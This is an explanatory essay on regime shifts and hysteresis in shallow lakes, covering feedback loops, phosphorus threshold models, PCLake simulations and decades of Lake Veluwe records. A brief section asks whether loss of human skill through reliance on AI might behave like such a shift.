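# Reversing regime shifts in lakes, reefs and grasslands, and what the record suggests about recovering from AI dependence

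## What a regime shift is and what reversing one means

A regime shift is a large, lasting change in how an ecosystem is organised. In *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) give the examples of seaweed taking over a coral reef, forest giving way to savanna, and a clear lake turning green with algae. Such changes can happen quickly, and they often outlast their cause, so the old ecosystem may not return even after people remove the cause, for instance by building a sewage works. Ecologists worked out much of this by studying shallow lakes, so a shallow lake is the place to begin.

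A shallow lake might be about two metres deep, with farms on one side and a small town on the other. Wind mixes the water from top to bottom through the summer. The water is clear, and enough light reaches the bed for small plants to grow almost everywhere. Then fertiliser and sewage start to wash in. The lake's nutrient load is the amount of phosphorus or nitrogen that enters it each year, as distinct from the concentration in its water.

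At first the plants benefit from the extra nutrients. Taller species replace the small ones and fill the water, and anglers and boaters complain about the weed. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, warns that the sequence is poorly documented, but most researchers agree that algae then thicken in the open water and form a film on the leaves, shading the plants until the vegetation collapses. Weed control can bring on the same result sooner, because algal blooms and wind-stirred mud tend to follow once the plants are gone. There is little warning either way, since the water often stays about as clear as before while nutrients build up, and then abruptly turns murky.

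The town now treats its sewage and the nutrient load falls, but the lake stays green. One reason is that the mud stored phosphorus during the years of enrichment. When the phosphorus concentration in the water drops, the mud releases some of its store and feeds the algae, a process lake scientists call internal loading. The stored phosphorus eventually runs down. The other reason is that the lake's new inhabitants keep it murky.

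### What holds each state in place

Plants clear the water in several ways. They shield the lake bed from waves, so less mud rises. They take up nutrients that algae would otherwise use. They also shelter large zooplankton such as *Daphnia*, water fleas that filter algae out of the water and hide from fish among the stems by day. Some plants shade the algae or release substances that inhibit them. According to Scheffer, the importance of each effect varies from lake to lake, but all of them make the water clearer, which lets in more light and helps more plants grow, and those plants clear the water further. An experiment in the middle of the twentieth century showed that plants reduce algae. Later, Danish surveys found that lakes with dense underwater plants are clearer than comparable lakes without them, a difference that the surveys alone could not attribute to the plants, since plants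 also grow better in clear water.

Without plants, each of these effects reverses. Fish eat the exposed *Daphnia* until too few remain to control the algae. Fish that dig in the bottom for food come to dominate, and their digging lifts mud and moves phosphorus from the bed into the water. Waves do the same to the bare sediment. New seedlings get little light and have no stable sediment to root in.

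To check that these loops are self-reinforcing, Scheffer draws an arrow for each effect, marks it plus or minus, and multiplies the signs along a path. More plants mean less stirred-up mud (minus), more mud means murkier water (plus), and murkier water means fewer plants (minus). Two minuses and a plus multiply to a plus, so an increase in plants leads to a further increase. The same method shows that murkiness also reinforces itself, along every route in the diagram.

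Loops of this kind can give a lake alternative stable states, meaning two or more conditions that can each persist under the same pressure. Pressure is an outside influence that people can raise or lower, which for a lake is the nutrient load. The loops alone do not prove that a given lake has two states. Lakes very poor in nutrients are rarely murky whatever happens to their plants, and lakes with a very high load rarely keep plants, so both states are possible only at loads in between. In deep lakes, plants can grow only in a narrow strip along the edge and have too little effect on the open water for the argument to work. The word "stable" is not literal either, since weather and population swings constantly disturb lakes. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, concede that "dynamic regime" would be more correct but keep "state" for clarity.

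### Thresholds and the ways back

Suppose the nutrient load on the lake rises slowly, year after year. The level at which the plants vanish is the flip threshold. If the town then lowers the load just as slowly, the level at which the plants come back without other help is the return threshold. If the two thresholds were the same, undoing the last bit of damage would restore the lake. When the return threshold is lower, the lake shows hysteresis, a word that physicists coined for magnetised iron, as Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) recall in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*. Restoring the conditions of the year before the collapse is then not enough. People have to lower the load further, and the extra reduction is the overshoot. With invented numbers, if the plants disappear at a load of ten tonnes a year and return at six, the overshoot is four tonnes a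 year. The Dutch Lake Veluwe is the standard real case.

These thresholds have other names. In *Eutrophication Thresholds*, Carpenter, Foley and Turner call them a eutrophication threshold and a lower oligotrophy threshold, from the terms for nutrient-rich and nutrient-poor water. Modellers often refer to two critical nutrient loads.

A common picture of a regime shift is a marble on hilly ground. The marble is the lake, and it lies in one of two valleys, the clear state or the murky state. The nutrient load sets the shape of the ground. A sustained cut in that load, for example through permanent sewage treatment, makes the murky valley shallower until, at the return threshold, it disappears and the marble rolls into the clear one. A one-off intervention, which is a short, direct change to the lake itself, pushes the marble over the hill without changing the ground.

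The usual way to push a murky lake into the clear state is to remove most of its fish. This is a form of biomanipulation, the altering of a lake's food web to make the water clear. With few fish left, *Daphnia* multiply and graze down the algae, the mud settles, and light reaches the bed. If plants then establish themselves, they can keep the water clear after the fish return. Scheffer and colleagues call such removals "shock therapy" and report from whole-lake experiments that they can restore a lasting clear state, provided that the nutrient level is not too high. Where the nutrient load is so high that only the murky state is stable, the lake relapses, returning to the degraded state after an apparent recovery. A partial cut in nutrients followed by a fish removal may therefore work where either measure alone would fail, since the cut makes the clear state stable again and the removal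 moves the lake into it.

A brief disturbance can also push a lake in the wrong direction. Simulations in *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* suggest that one heavy mowing of the water plants may be enough to turn a clear lake murky when its nutrient load lies between the two thresholds.

Ecologists have not always distinguished pushes from pressures. Beisner et al. (2003) attribute some of the dispute among experimenters over what counts as evidence to two different uses of the phrase "alternative stable states." One, from population ecology, concerns changes to the populations themselves, and the other concerns changes in the conditions around them.

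### Three murky lakes that look alike from the shore

A lake that is green ten years after its sewage works opened could be in at least three situations.

The lake may simply be slow to recover. A lag is a delay in recovery that ends without any further cut in pressure. Lags of a decade or more are common. In *Lake responses to reduced nutrient loading*, a synthesis of 35 lakes, Jeppesen, Søndergaard and colleagues found that phosphorus from the sediment delayed recovery, and that in most of the lakes phosphorus in the water settled at a new level after 10 to 15 years. Lags can also be far longer. Hinterthuer (2024), in *Researchers Identify Five "Phases of Recovery" for a Nutrient Polluted Lake*, describes a computer model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin that Paul Hanson's team built on four decades of measurements. When the team simulated drastic cuts in phosphorus, the water became noticeably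 clearer at once, but then progress stalled. Heavy algal growth and oxygen-starved deep water persisted for decades, in some runs for more than a century, before improvement sped up. These results are simulated, and nobody has watched a lake for that long, but they show how a policy that is working can look like a failure for a manager's whole career.

The load may instead have levelled off between the two thresholds, where the murky state is as stable as the clear one was. Waiting will not clear the lake, so the town must cut the load further or intervene in the lake directly.

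In some lakes, no cut in phosphorus input may be enough. In 1999 Carpenter et al. sorted nutrient-rich lakes by their response to lower phosphorus input alone. Reversible lakes recover immediately and in proportion to the cut, hysteretic lakes need an extreme reduction for a period, and irreversible lakes do not recover by this means. An irreversible lake can recycle so much phosphorus from its own bed that the outside supply hardly matters, so clearing it requires treating the lake itself. The scheme has no category for slow lakes, which eventually recover as reversible lakes do but look hysteretic or irreversible during the lag.

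A manager who mistakes hysteresis for a lag will wait for a recovery that does not come. The opposite mistake wastes money on deeper nutrient cuts or fish removals that the lake did not need. Field records alone seldom show which of the two is present. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) treat such records as a source of hints and consider experiments and models necessary for a diagnosis.

The Bay of Quinte, on the Canadian side of Lake Ontario, shows how hard it can be to identify a regime shift and its cause. Phosphorus inputs fell steeply from the late 1970s into the 1990s, yet plants and water clarity recovered only a little. The water cleared markedly after 1994, but by then zebra mussels had invaded the bay. Since 2003 it has become less clear again. *Hysteresis, long transient, or large perturbation?* (Cuddington and Currie, 2019) compares more than 40 years of data with the rival explanations.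 One was hysteresis. Another was that the murky state was no longer stable but the bay remained near it, as a system close to a threshold can for a very long time. Under either explanation, the mussels might have given the bay a large push toward clear water. Secchi depth, the depth at which a lowered disc disappears from sight, clearly indicated a regime shift, but total phosphorus, plant cover and a second measure of clarity were less definite.

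Thresholds are also hard to pin down in advance. Even with 30 years of phosphorus budgets for Lake Mendota and one of the best lake databases in the world, Carpenter and colleagues could not estimate either threshold precisely. Their simulations suggested that people could measure a threshold precisely by crossing it, which in the case of the flip would be "an expensive disaster". Some lake ecologists doubt the two-state account itself. In *Does the theory of alternative stable states in shallow lakes stand the test of time*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues argue that long records make the theory unnecessary for explaining how algae respond to nutrients.

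### Where the idea came from

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling challenged the view, held by most ecologists until the 1970s, that a disturbed ecosystem would head back towards one natural end point. He distinguished stability, a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, from resilience, its ability to absorb change and keep the same relationships among its parts. He argued that a system could have several "domains of attraction", regions within which it tends to stay, and that a large enough disturbance could move it from one to another.

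Holling's evidence was mostly about fish. Lake herring in Lake Erie collapsed in the early 1920s, before the worst deterioration of the water, and did not recover when fishing eased. In Windermere, in England, an experimental fishery that began in 1939 trapped perch heavily. Nobody had removed perch from the lake's north basin since 1947, but the population still showed no tendency to return to its old level. On arid cattle land in the western United States, a 17-year experiment indicated that once invading trees were big and dense enough to use up the soil moisture, taking the cattle away would not bring the grass back, and someone would have to remove the trees. Holling admitted that this sample was biased and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered fully, most of them open ones that species could recolonise from outside. Lakes whose towns had diverted their sewage were gradually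 returning towards their old condition, but nutrients in the sediment slowed them, so lags in recovery were part of the subject from the start.

In 1977 the theoretical ecologist Robert May showed that simple models of one or two species could have more than one equilibrium, and applied the idea to grazing land, insect pests and human parasites. Evidence from nature came later, and the first experimental examples were heavily criticized. Shallow lakes provided better evidence, largely because managers were failing to restore them. By the early 1990s many lakes had stayed murky after costly cuts in nutrients, and some had cleared after people removed fish. In 1993 Marten Scheffer and colleagues combined the two observations in a graph. It assumes that nutrients make water murkier, plants make it clearer, and plants vanish beyond a certain murkiness, and these three assumptions are enough to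 produce two thresholds.

The idea has since spread widely and its meaning has loosened, so how long a change must persist to count as lasting depends partly on the field. Rocha and colleagues note that coral scientists speak of "phase shifts" and expect them to last at least five years, while oceanographers expect a regime to last for decades.

### Why the question now arises for AI

Firms, public offices and individuals are handing work to artificial intelligence, and they may lose the ability to take it back. The staff who knew how to do the job leave or fall out of practice, no one trains successors, and eventually nobody on hand can tell a good result from a bad one. AI dependence is reliance on AI that has reduced the ability of people or institutions to do, check or take back the work. Human control is the practical ability of people to direct, correct, replace or stop the AI systems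 they use. In the lake analogy, which still has to be tested, reliance on AI is the pressure. It is an open question whether using AI less would be enough to restore what people had lost, or whether they would have to cut back to well below the level at which the trouble began, or retrain directly, as one restocks a lake with plants. Krueger and colleagues observe that ideas about tipping points have become more widely applicable but less precise as they moved between fields, and they ask which properties, such as abruptness or irreversibility, carry over in each case. Lost skill might come back smoothly with practice, or after a lag, without hysteresis. Unlike lake plants, people can also see the loss coming and decide to keep a skill alive.

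## Models of why recovery can need a deeper cut

One short equation produces both of a lake's thresholds, and solving it puts a number on the overshoot. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, used it when they sorted lakes into reversible, hysteretic and irreversible ones. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, then scaled it so that only two numbers are left to choose:

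dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the phosphorus in the water, and the left-hand side is its rate of change. The load, a, is the rate at which phosphorus enters the lake. The rate of loss, b, covers phosphorus that sinks to the bed, flows out of the lake or ends up in living things other than algae. The last term is release from the sediment, which depends on how much phosphorus the water already holds.

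Plotted against x, the release term is shaped like a stretched S. Gromov and Upmann (2021), in *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes*, a survey of two decades of work on the equation, explain that the bed stores phosphorus up to a critical level, after which release climbs steeply and then flattens as the sediment saturates. Mäler and colleagues call the level that governs this the "anoxic level". The usual explanation is that algae sink and rot, the rotting uses up oxygen, and mud without oxygen releases its phosphorus, which feeds more algae. Unlike the leak from old mud that delays recovery in many lakes, release in the equation continues as long as the water stays rich in phosphorus.

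Scaling removes the units. When x is 1, the lake bed releases phosphorus at half its maximum rate. A load of 0.1 is a tenth of that maximum rate.

The lake's phosphorus level holds steady where gains equal losses. On a graph, losses form a straight line of slope b and gains form the S-curve raised by the load, so the two can cross up to three times. When there are three crossings, the outer two are the clear and murky states. The middle one is unstable, because a lake with slightly more phosphorus gains it faster than it loses it and turns murky, while a lake with slightly less turns clear.

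The steepest part of the S has a slope of 3√3/8, about 0.65. If b is larger than that, losses rise faster than release at every x, so the lines cross only once and the lake is reversible. With no load, a lake can stay murky only if release alone replaces the losses. That requires b = x/(1 + x²), and the right-hand side never exceeds ½. So the lake is hysteretic if b is between ½ and 0.65, and no cut in load brings a murky lake back if b is ½ or less.

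### Three loss rates, three different answers

At a threshold, two of the crossings merge, so the loss line just touches the gains curve. That happens where b = 2x/(1 + x²)². Substituting each solution x into a = bx − x²/(1 + x²) gives a threshold load.

With b = 0.60, the value Mäler and colleagues used, the lake flips at a load of 0.102 and returns at 0.090, so the load has to fall about 12% below the flip point. With b = 0.52, the lake flips at 0.074 and returns only at 0.020, roughly a quarter of the load that caused the flip. With b = 0.48, it flips at 0.062 and the return threshold is −0.020. Because the load can't be negative, this lake stays murky even at zero load, settling at x = 4/3, where it loses 0.64 and the bed puts back 0.64.

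These three lakes differ by a fifth in one parameter. Mäler and colleagues note that parameter estimates vary considerably from lake to lake, so the equation is much more useful for explaining hysteresis than for setting a phosphorus target.

The value of b also changes. Before scaling, it equals the loss rate times the anoxic level, divided by the maximum release rate. Years of enrichment load the mud with phosphorus and raise that maximum, which lowers b. If the maximum rose by a quarter and nothing else changed, b would fall from 0.60 to 0.48, and a lake that could have recovered with a modest overshoot would no longer recover at all. Delay therefore makes recovery harder. Carpenter's lecture slides at the ICTP, a theoretical physics centre in Trieste, describe the same effect, with phosphorus in the mud weakening the clear state and strengthening the murky one.

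Overshoot also understates the cut needed, because it is measured from the flip threshold and polluters seldom stop there. In the model by Mäler and colleagues, each community around the lake gains the logarithm of its phosphorus load and loses an amount that grows with the square of x. With b = 0.60 and equal weights on gain and loss, the best joint load is about 0.100, very close to the flip threshold. Two communities that do not cooperate can settle at a total load of 0.101 with a clear lake, or 0.211 with a murky one. From 0.211 they would have to cut the load by 57% to reach the return threshold, although the overshoot is 12%. Once the lake had cleared, they could let the load rise again to 0.100.

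Recovery is still slow just below the return threshold, because gains and losses almost cancel near the former murky state and the lake lingers there. The delay is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance below the threshold, so going four times as far below it roughly halves the delay. A manager who stops at the bare minimum may face this delay as well as hysteresis.

### Removing phosphorus once

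Suppose b = 0.52 again and the town can cut its load to 0.05 but no further. A clear lake flips at 0.074 and a murky one recovers only at 0.020, so at 0.05 a murky lake stays murky however long the town waits. At this load the clear state is at x = 0.126, the murky state at 1.314 and the unstable point between them at 0.579. Removing 56% of the phosphorus from the murky lake at once puts it just below the unstable point, and it then drifts down to the clear state with no further cut. Removing 55% leaves it just above that point, and it returns to the murky state.

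The share to remove depends heavily on the load, as the same calculation shows at two neighbouring loads.

| Load (b = 0.52) | Clear state | Unstable point | Murky state | Share to remove once | Later pulse that would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.066 | 0.750 | 1.165 | 36% | 0.684 |
| 0.05 | 0.126 | 0.579 | 1.314 | 56% | 0.453 |
| 0.07 | 0.236 | 0.401 | 1.420 | 72% | 0.165 |

A sustained cut that falls short of the return threshold still helps, because it reduces the size of the removal needed and makes the clear state more resilient afterwards.

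At a load of 0.03, even the lake with b = 0.48 would shift to the clear state and stay there if about 63% of its phosphorus were removed. Mäler and colleagues write that only changing b, for instance by releasing a certain kind of fish, can restore an irreversible lake, but their equation also allows recovery by removing phosphorus from the lake.

The model's logic carries over to biomanipulation, in that a push has to reach a minimum size and that minimum grows with the load. The percentages shouldn't be used as fishing targets, because the equation contains no fish or plants, and biomanipulation mostly works by changing what eats the algae and what stirs up the mud.

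### If the mud can run out

The equation treats the sediment as a store of phosphorus that never empties. Carpenter later built a version, described by Gromov and Upmann, with three pools of phosphorus in the catchment's soil, the lake water and the lake bed. Phosphorus leaks from the soil into the lake and moves in both directions between the water and the bed. Some flows out downstream, and a little stays buried in the bed for good.

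Add up the water and the bed in this version and the exchanges between them cancel. What is left is the inflow from the soil, minus the outflow, minus burial. If nothing came in, the total could only fall, and even the lake with no return threshold would clear in the end. The trap with b = 0.48 is permanent only because the short equation holds the store in the bed constant, however much of it the bed releases. Over a century it might turn out to be a very long lag. (With a steady inflow the three-pool version can still have two stable states.)

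But phosphorus also enters lakes from the surrounding land. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, Carpenter argues that decades of over-fertilising have left so much phosphorus in farmland that eroding soil will go on supplying lakes, and that only substantial changes in soil management can reverse this kind of enrichment. The pressure on a lake can therefore continue after fertiliser use falls, and a town may believe it has made a sustained cut when it has only stopped adding to the phosphorus stored in the soil uphill.

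### PCLake: the same question with a whole food web

Lake managers who need a figure for a particular lake often use PCLake, a simulation model that Dutch researchers have developed over more than two decades. It tracks nutrients through water, mud, algae, water plants, zooplankton, bottom animals and fish. Its builders calibrated it on data from more than 40 lakes. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* gives the standard settings: a lake 2 metres deep and 1 kilometre across in the direction of the wind, on lightly clayish soil, with no marsh and an inflow of 20 millimetres a day.

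PCLake can't be solved by hand, so modellers find its thresholds by running it repeatedly. At each nutrient load, they start one run from a clear lake and another from a murky lake and let both settle. If the two runs settle into different states, the lake has alternative stable states at that load. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* cites earlier analyses finding that such states are most likely in lakes less than 4 metres deep.

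Janse, Domis and colleagues (2008), in *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*, did this for many kinds of lake. The critical loads are lower in lakes that are larger, deeper or slower to renew their water, because large lakes have bigger waves, deep lakes have darker beds, and slow renewal gives algae time to build up. The loads rise with the area of marsh relative to the lake and with the intensity of fishing, and they differ between types of sediment. A threshold from one lake is therefore a poor guide to another.

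They advise managers to cut nutrients when the actual load is far above the upper threshold. When the load is near that threshold or somewhat below it, they suggest trying to raise the thresholds themselves, for example by reshaping the lake or its water flow. When the load is well between the two thresholds, they recommend forcing the switch by intervening in the food web. Raising the thresholds has no counterpart in the marble picture or in a simple nutrient target, and in the short equation it amounts to raising b.

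### How much of the overshoot comes from the model

The size of the gap depends on how PCLake represents the lake. In the original model, the two critical loads are roughly 2 and 1 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre a day, so recovery requires halving the load that caused the collapse. Hilt, Alirangues Nuñez and colleagues (2018), in *Response of Submerged Macrophyte Communities to External and Internal Restoration Measures*, adapted the model to follow water plants during recovery and got about 1.3 and 1.06, which reduces the required cut to under a fifth. Their version also has an intermediate stage, with clear water in spring and murky water in summer, because a film of algae on the leaves smothers the plants later in the season. Measurements taken only in August would miss this partial recovery.

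How a model represents depth also matters. The original PCLake gives a lake a single depth, so the entire bed loses light at once. Andersen, Nielsen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting ecosystem state changes in shallow lakes using an aquatic ecosystem model*, suspected that this caused some of the abruptness of the modelled shifts. They modelled Lake Hinge in Denmark, which averages 1.2 metres deep, as 16 layers of water, each with its own patch of sediment. They then simulated 60 years at each of 75 phosphorus loads, from 98% below the current load to 50% above it, starting from both murky and clear water.

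The simulated Lake Hinge began to change state after a load cut of only 16 to 20%. Plants returned gradually, covering about 26% of the bed once the load had been cut by 74%. Some hysteresis remained, because at the uncut load the run that started clear kept plants on about 12% of the bed, whereas surveys of the lake had found 5% or less. The shift came at a load of 7 to 7.4 milligrams per square metre a day, several times the standard lake's threshold. A high threshold is expected because Lake Hinge replaces its water in 16 days in winter and 32 in summer, against about 100 days for the standard lake, and its mud is rich in iron, which binds phosphorus.

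The gradual result also deserves some caution. Andersen and colleagues tuned 143 parameters, and their model reproduced water temperature almost perfectly, but it accounted for only 9% of the variation in plant cover, the variable that matters most for the shift. The exercise does show that changing the model's geometry, while keeping the same biology, can turn an abrupt shift into a gradual one. Krueger and colleagues list depth profile, patchiness, water circulation and fluctuating conditions among the things that decide whether a lake has two states, and the short equation leaves out all four.

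A model with hysteresis shows that a certain set of processes is sufficient to cause it. If sediment release follows a steep enough S-shaped curve and losses are slow enough, recovery necessarily requires a deeper cut. Whether a given lake has such a curve has to be measured. Gromov and Upmann say that researchers usually set the exponent in the release term to 2 to keep the mathematics tractable, and that with an exponent below 1 the second stable state would vanish. Likewise, building a fold into a model of firms' reliance on AI would not show that real firms' reliance has one.

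Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Mechanism Model for Ecosystem Hysteresis*, describe ecosystem hysteresis with a single formula, in which one function stands for the feedbacks that drive a change and another for those that resist it. A parameter K measures how hard recovery is, and the curve folds only above a critical K. Fitted to data from Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, the formula puts recovery at less than a third of the phosphorus concentration at which the lake flipped. In two cases, Hao and colleagues also reconstructed the recovery path from data on the collapse alone, which would be very useful to managers if it worked widely. But they state that the formula captures net effects and does not simulate the underlying biology. A good fit can therefore trace the loop in a lake's records without identifying its cause, and a long lag can also produce a loop.

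### What waiting costs

Threshold models describe where a lake ends up, but a manager also has to know what happens on the way. If the load on the lake with b = 0.52 creeps up to 0.08, just past the flip, phosphorus (x) starts to climb towards a murky state at about 1.47. If the town brings the load back to 0.05 while x is still below 0.579, the lake recovers without overshoot or removal. A few years later, once x has passed 0.579, the same cut no longer restores the lake.

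Martin, Schlüter and Blenckner (2020) argue in *The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems* that this window exists because the feedbacks that will hold the new state in place are still weak during the transition. They studied it by joining a classical regime-shift model of a lake to an agent-based model, in which simulated individuals respond to the state of the water and to one another. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Time is of essence when restoring ecosystems* (2020) calls the combined model LimnoSES. In the model, late policy and slow implementation both strongly affected how long restoration took, but individuals who acted under social pressure from others could make up for some of the municipality's delay. Research on regime shifts has concentrated on preventing them, and Martin and colleagues found few studies of lakes already in decline.

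In economic calculations by Mäler and colleagues, an ideal manager who does not discount the future too heavily steers the lake to the clear state wherever it starts. If the lake starts murky, the manager lowers the phosphorus load to around the return threshold, then lets it rise. A constant tax on phosphorus can lead several communities to that outcome if there are few of them, but may not if there are many. If people care little enough about clear water compared with farm output, the best policy in the model is to leave the lake murky, so whether to restore it depends on a value judgement as well as on the thresholds.

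### Storms during a recovery

Weather complicates this, since a storm can wash months' worth of phosphorus into a lake in a few days. Qin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoration potential of eutrophic shallow lakes in eastern China*, are calibrating PCLake on lakes that are partway through restoration. They combine modern monitoring with sediment cores that record about a century of enrichment. They then simulate future extreme weather together with human pressures. Their conference abstract gives no results yet.

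*Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (2018) subjects a minimal lake model to repeated pulses of phosphorus with recovery time in between. When the pulses are far apart, the lake can absorb any pulse smaller than the distance from its clear state to the unstable point. When they come in quick succession, the lake can't recover between them, and they act like a higher steady load. In principle, frequent storms can therefore push a lake past its flip threshold even if each storm would be harmless on its own.

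A recovering lake is most vulnerable to relapse when managers have cut its load the least. In the table above, a lake cleared by a one-off removal at a load of 0.07 relapses after a pulse of 0.165. At a load of 0.03, the pulse would have to be four times as large. Cutting the load beyond the point where a removal first becomes possible protects the lake against the next wet spring, and a calculation of thresholds alone leaves out this benefit.

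## Lakes whose nutrient supply was cut: what decades of monitoring show

Finding out whether a real lake has two thresholds requires monitoring it as its plants disappear and as they return. That takes decades, and few monitoring programmes have covered both the loss and the recovery. The Dutch programme on Lake Veluwe has, so ecologists often refer to this lake.

### Lake Veluwe

Dutch engineers created the lake in 1957 while reclaiming land from Lake IJsselmeer. It covers about 30 square kilometres and averages 1.5 metres deep. In its early years the bottom was visible everywhere, even in summer, and stoneworts, algae that grow from the bed like plants, covered more than half of it. Then sewage works and farm streams added nutrients to the water. The stoneworts thinned out during the 1960s and disappeared after 1969. *Planktothrix*, a thread-like blue-green alga, took over. It grows well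 in poor light and shades the water more than a mixture of other algae would. It bloomed all year, and a Secchi disc disappeared from view less than 20 centimetres down.

*Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) analyses more than 30 years of records from the lake. Surveyors began mapping the stoneworts in 1969 and counting zebra mussels in 1974, but observers had counted the water birds every month since 1957. Swans and coots eat stoneworts, and diving ducks eat mussels. In the years with data on both, the total weight of birds followed the food supply closely enough for the team to estimate the amounts of stoneworts and mussels in the 1960s from the bird counts.

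In the summer of 1969, stoneworts still had considerable cover, although phosphorus in the water already averaged more than 0.20 milligrams per litre. They returned around 1990, when the average had fallen below 0.10, so the concentration had to drop to less than half the level at which they had disappeared. Zebra mussels also disappeared at a higher concentration than the one at which they returned. The 0.20 figure is less certain than the 0.10 figure, because bird counts suggest that stonewort cover had already shrunk to about 10% in 1967, when phosphorus was an estimated 0.17.

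The large cut came in 1979, when the authorities lowered the phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre of lake a year to about 1 and began flushing the lake each winter with low-phosphorus water from the neighbouring polder. Phosphorus and algae both fell promptly to about a quarter of their peaks, but the water stayed murky.

### Why the mud mattered more than its phosphorus

The explanation lies in what was blocking the light. Ecologists can divide murkiness, measured as one over the Secchi depth, into contributions from the water itself, algae and other material. In a study of more than 200 shallow Dutch lakes, the water contributed 0.16 per metre, and algae contributed 0.011 per metre for every microgram of chlorophyll per litre. The rest came from other material, mostly suspended mud.

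In Lake Veluwe after 1979, algae contributed less than 0.5 to the total and the remainder stayed above 2. The total was 2.66, so the disc disappeared at about 38 centimetres. Without any algae, it would have disappeared at 46 centimetres. If the mud had settled and the algae had stayed, it would have been visible down to 1.5 metres, the average depth of the lake. Cutting phosphorus further could therefore have done very little by itself to improve the light.

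Loose material had collected on the bed during the years of enrichment, and wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring it up. The murkiness this caused built up mainly between 1974 and 1978, several years after the stoneworts had gone, so the lake became harder to restore while it was already murky.

Phosphorus release from the lake bed, which prevents recovery in Carpenter and Mäler's equation, played a minor part here. The flushing replaced the water quickly, the water was well buffered against changes in acidity, and much of it seeped into the polder. Ibelings and colleagues did find hysteresis, but of a kind the equation does not describe, so a manager who fitted the equation to this lake would have looked for the wrong remedy.

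### From patches of clear water to a clear lake

*Planktothrix* remained dominant until the mid-1980s. A run of severe winters then left few filaments alive to start the next summer's bloom, and a more varied mix of algae replaced it. A few years later, stoneworts began to grow back in the shallowest water. The water above them was clear, but the water over the deeper bed was still murky, and the boundary between the two was sharp. When a storm clouded the clear patches, they soon cleared again.

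Ibelings and colleagues treat the years from 1986 to 1995 as a third stable state, in which clear and murky water existed side by side, but those years may instead have been a slow transition. The stoneworts were spreading during part of that time, and the intermediate years did not differ significantly from the murky ones in the measures tested until the team added data from neighboring Lake Wolderwijd.

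From 1993 to 1998 commercial fishing took about 30 kilograms of bream per hectare each year, and the stock fell from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. The stoneworts moved into deeper water. Zebra mussels, which need a firm bed with little settling silt, returned in large numbers. In 1996, 17 years after the nutrient supply was cut, the whole lake turned clear. The mussels filter algae out of the water, but they probably helped the lake clear rather than triggering the change. Over the eight years with mussel data, stonewort cover accounted for 64% of the variation in murkiness and mussel density for 16%.

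The clear state has had setbacks. Rijkswaterstaat (2005), the Dutch national water authority, reported that the Veluwe lakes regularly met their long-term targets between 1998 and 2001, with a summer Secchi depth of more than a metre and 0.04 to 0.06 milligrams of phosphorus per litre. In 2001 and 2002 phosphorus rose sharply, algae increased and the water became less clear. Ibelings and colleagues link the loss of clarity in 2002 to large-scale dredging and record rainfall, and note that the water cleared again after the dredging ended. In 2018 Hilt and colleagues still listed Lake Veluwe as clear, with plants on 30 to 85% of its bed since 1996. The lakes to its south in the same chain have done less well: in *Water- en oeverplanten stagnante rijkswateren, MWTL meetjaar 2024*, Bronkhorst (2025) found thinner plant cover there in 2024 than in earlier years and rated it "moderate", short of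 the ecological target.

Hysteresis can now help keep the lake clear. Ibelings and colleagues cite an assessment that the clear state should survive phosphorus concentrations of 0.10 to 0.15 milligrams per litre, at which the murky lake had not recovered, provided that people look after the stoneworts, mussels and fish.

### How long phosphorus in the bed delays recovery

Lake Veluwe was unusual in storing so little phosphorus. For most other lakes, the 35-lake synthesis by Jeppesen and colleagues gives the best estimate of the delay in recovery. They sent questionnaires to the scientists who knew each lake and gathered measurements at five-year intervals, starting from the year of highest load. Twenty-two of the lakes were shallow, and the recovery periods ran from 5 to 35 years.

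If flushing were the only process at work, three complete changes of water would remove 95% of the surplus phosphorus from a well-mixed lake. Lake Veluwe changes its water about every seven weeks, so five months would be enough. To see how the lakes actually responded, the team compared each one with a standard formula. It divides the phosphorus concentration in the inflow by one plus the square root of the lake's water renewal time in years. By this formula, a lake that renews its water every three months should settle at two-thirds of the inflow concentration.

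For the first five to ten years, most lakes held more phosphorus than the formula predicted. After 10 to 15 years they were close to the predicted level. Lakes with fast renewal were only slightly quicker, probably because many of them had received more phosphorus in the past and had more of it in their beds. These are averages over lakes of many kinds, mostly in northern Europe, and about a third of the lakes are Danish. Without the Danish lakes, some of the trends lost statistical significance. Among the shallow lakes, for instance, the share with clearer water dropped from 77% to 54%.

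Unlike phosphorus, nitrogen accumulates little in the mud, because bacteria there turn it into gas. In the 35-lake data, it usually responded in less than five years. In a newer Danish study, *Recovery of lakes from eutrophication*, Jeppesen, Sørensen and colleagues (2024) found that they could predict a lake's nitrogen well from the amount entering it, the lake's depth and the time the lake takes to renew its water. They then followed ten lakes over 30 years to look for lasting effects of stored nitrogen. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that nitrogen settles sooner than phosphorus in temperate shallow lakes.

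The lake bed releases most of its phosphorus in the warm months, so water quality improves last in summer, when people visit. In 2002, managers of Lake Wuli, a bay of Lake Taihu in China with an average depth of 2 metres, cut it off from polluted rivers, dredged some of the mud and removed some fish ponds. In *The long-term change in phytoplankton nutrient limitation following external nutrient loading reduction*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the years up to 2002 with 2008 to 2019. Average nitrogen fell from 5.83 to 1.31 milligrams per litre, and winter phosphorus fell by 62%. Summer phosphorus fell only from 0.17 to 0.15 milligrams per litre and summer algae by about a fifth, and neither change was statistically significant.

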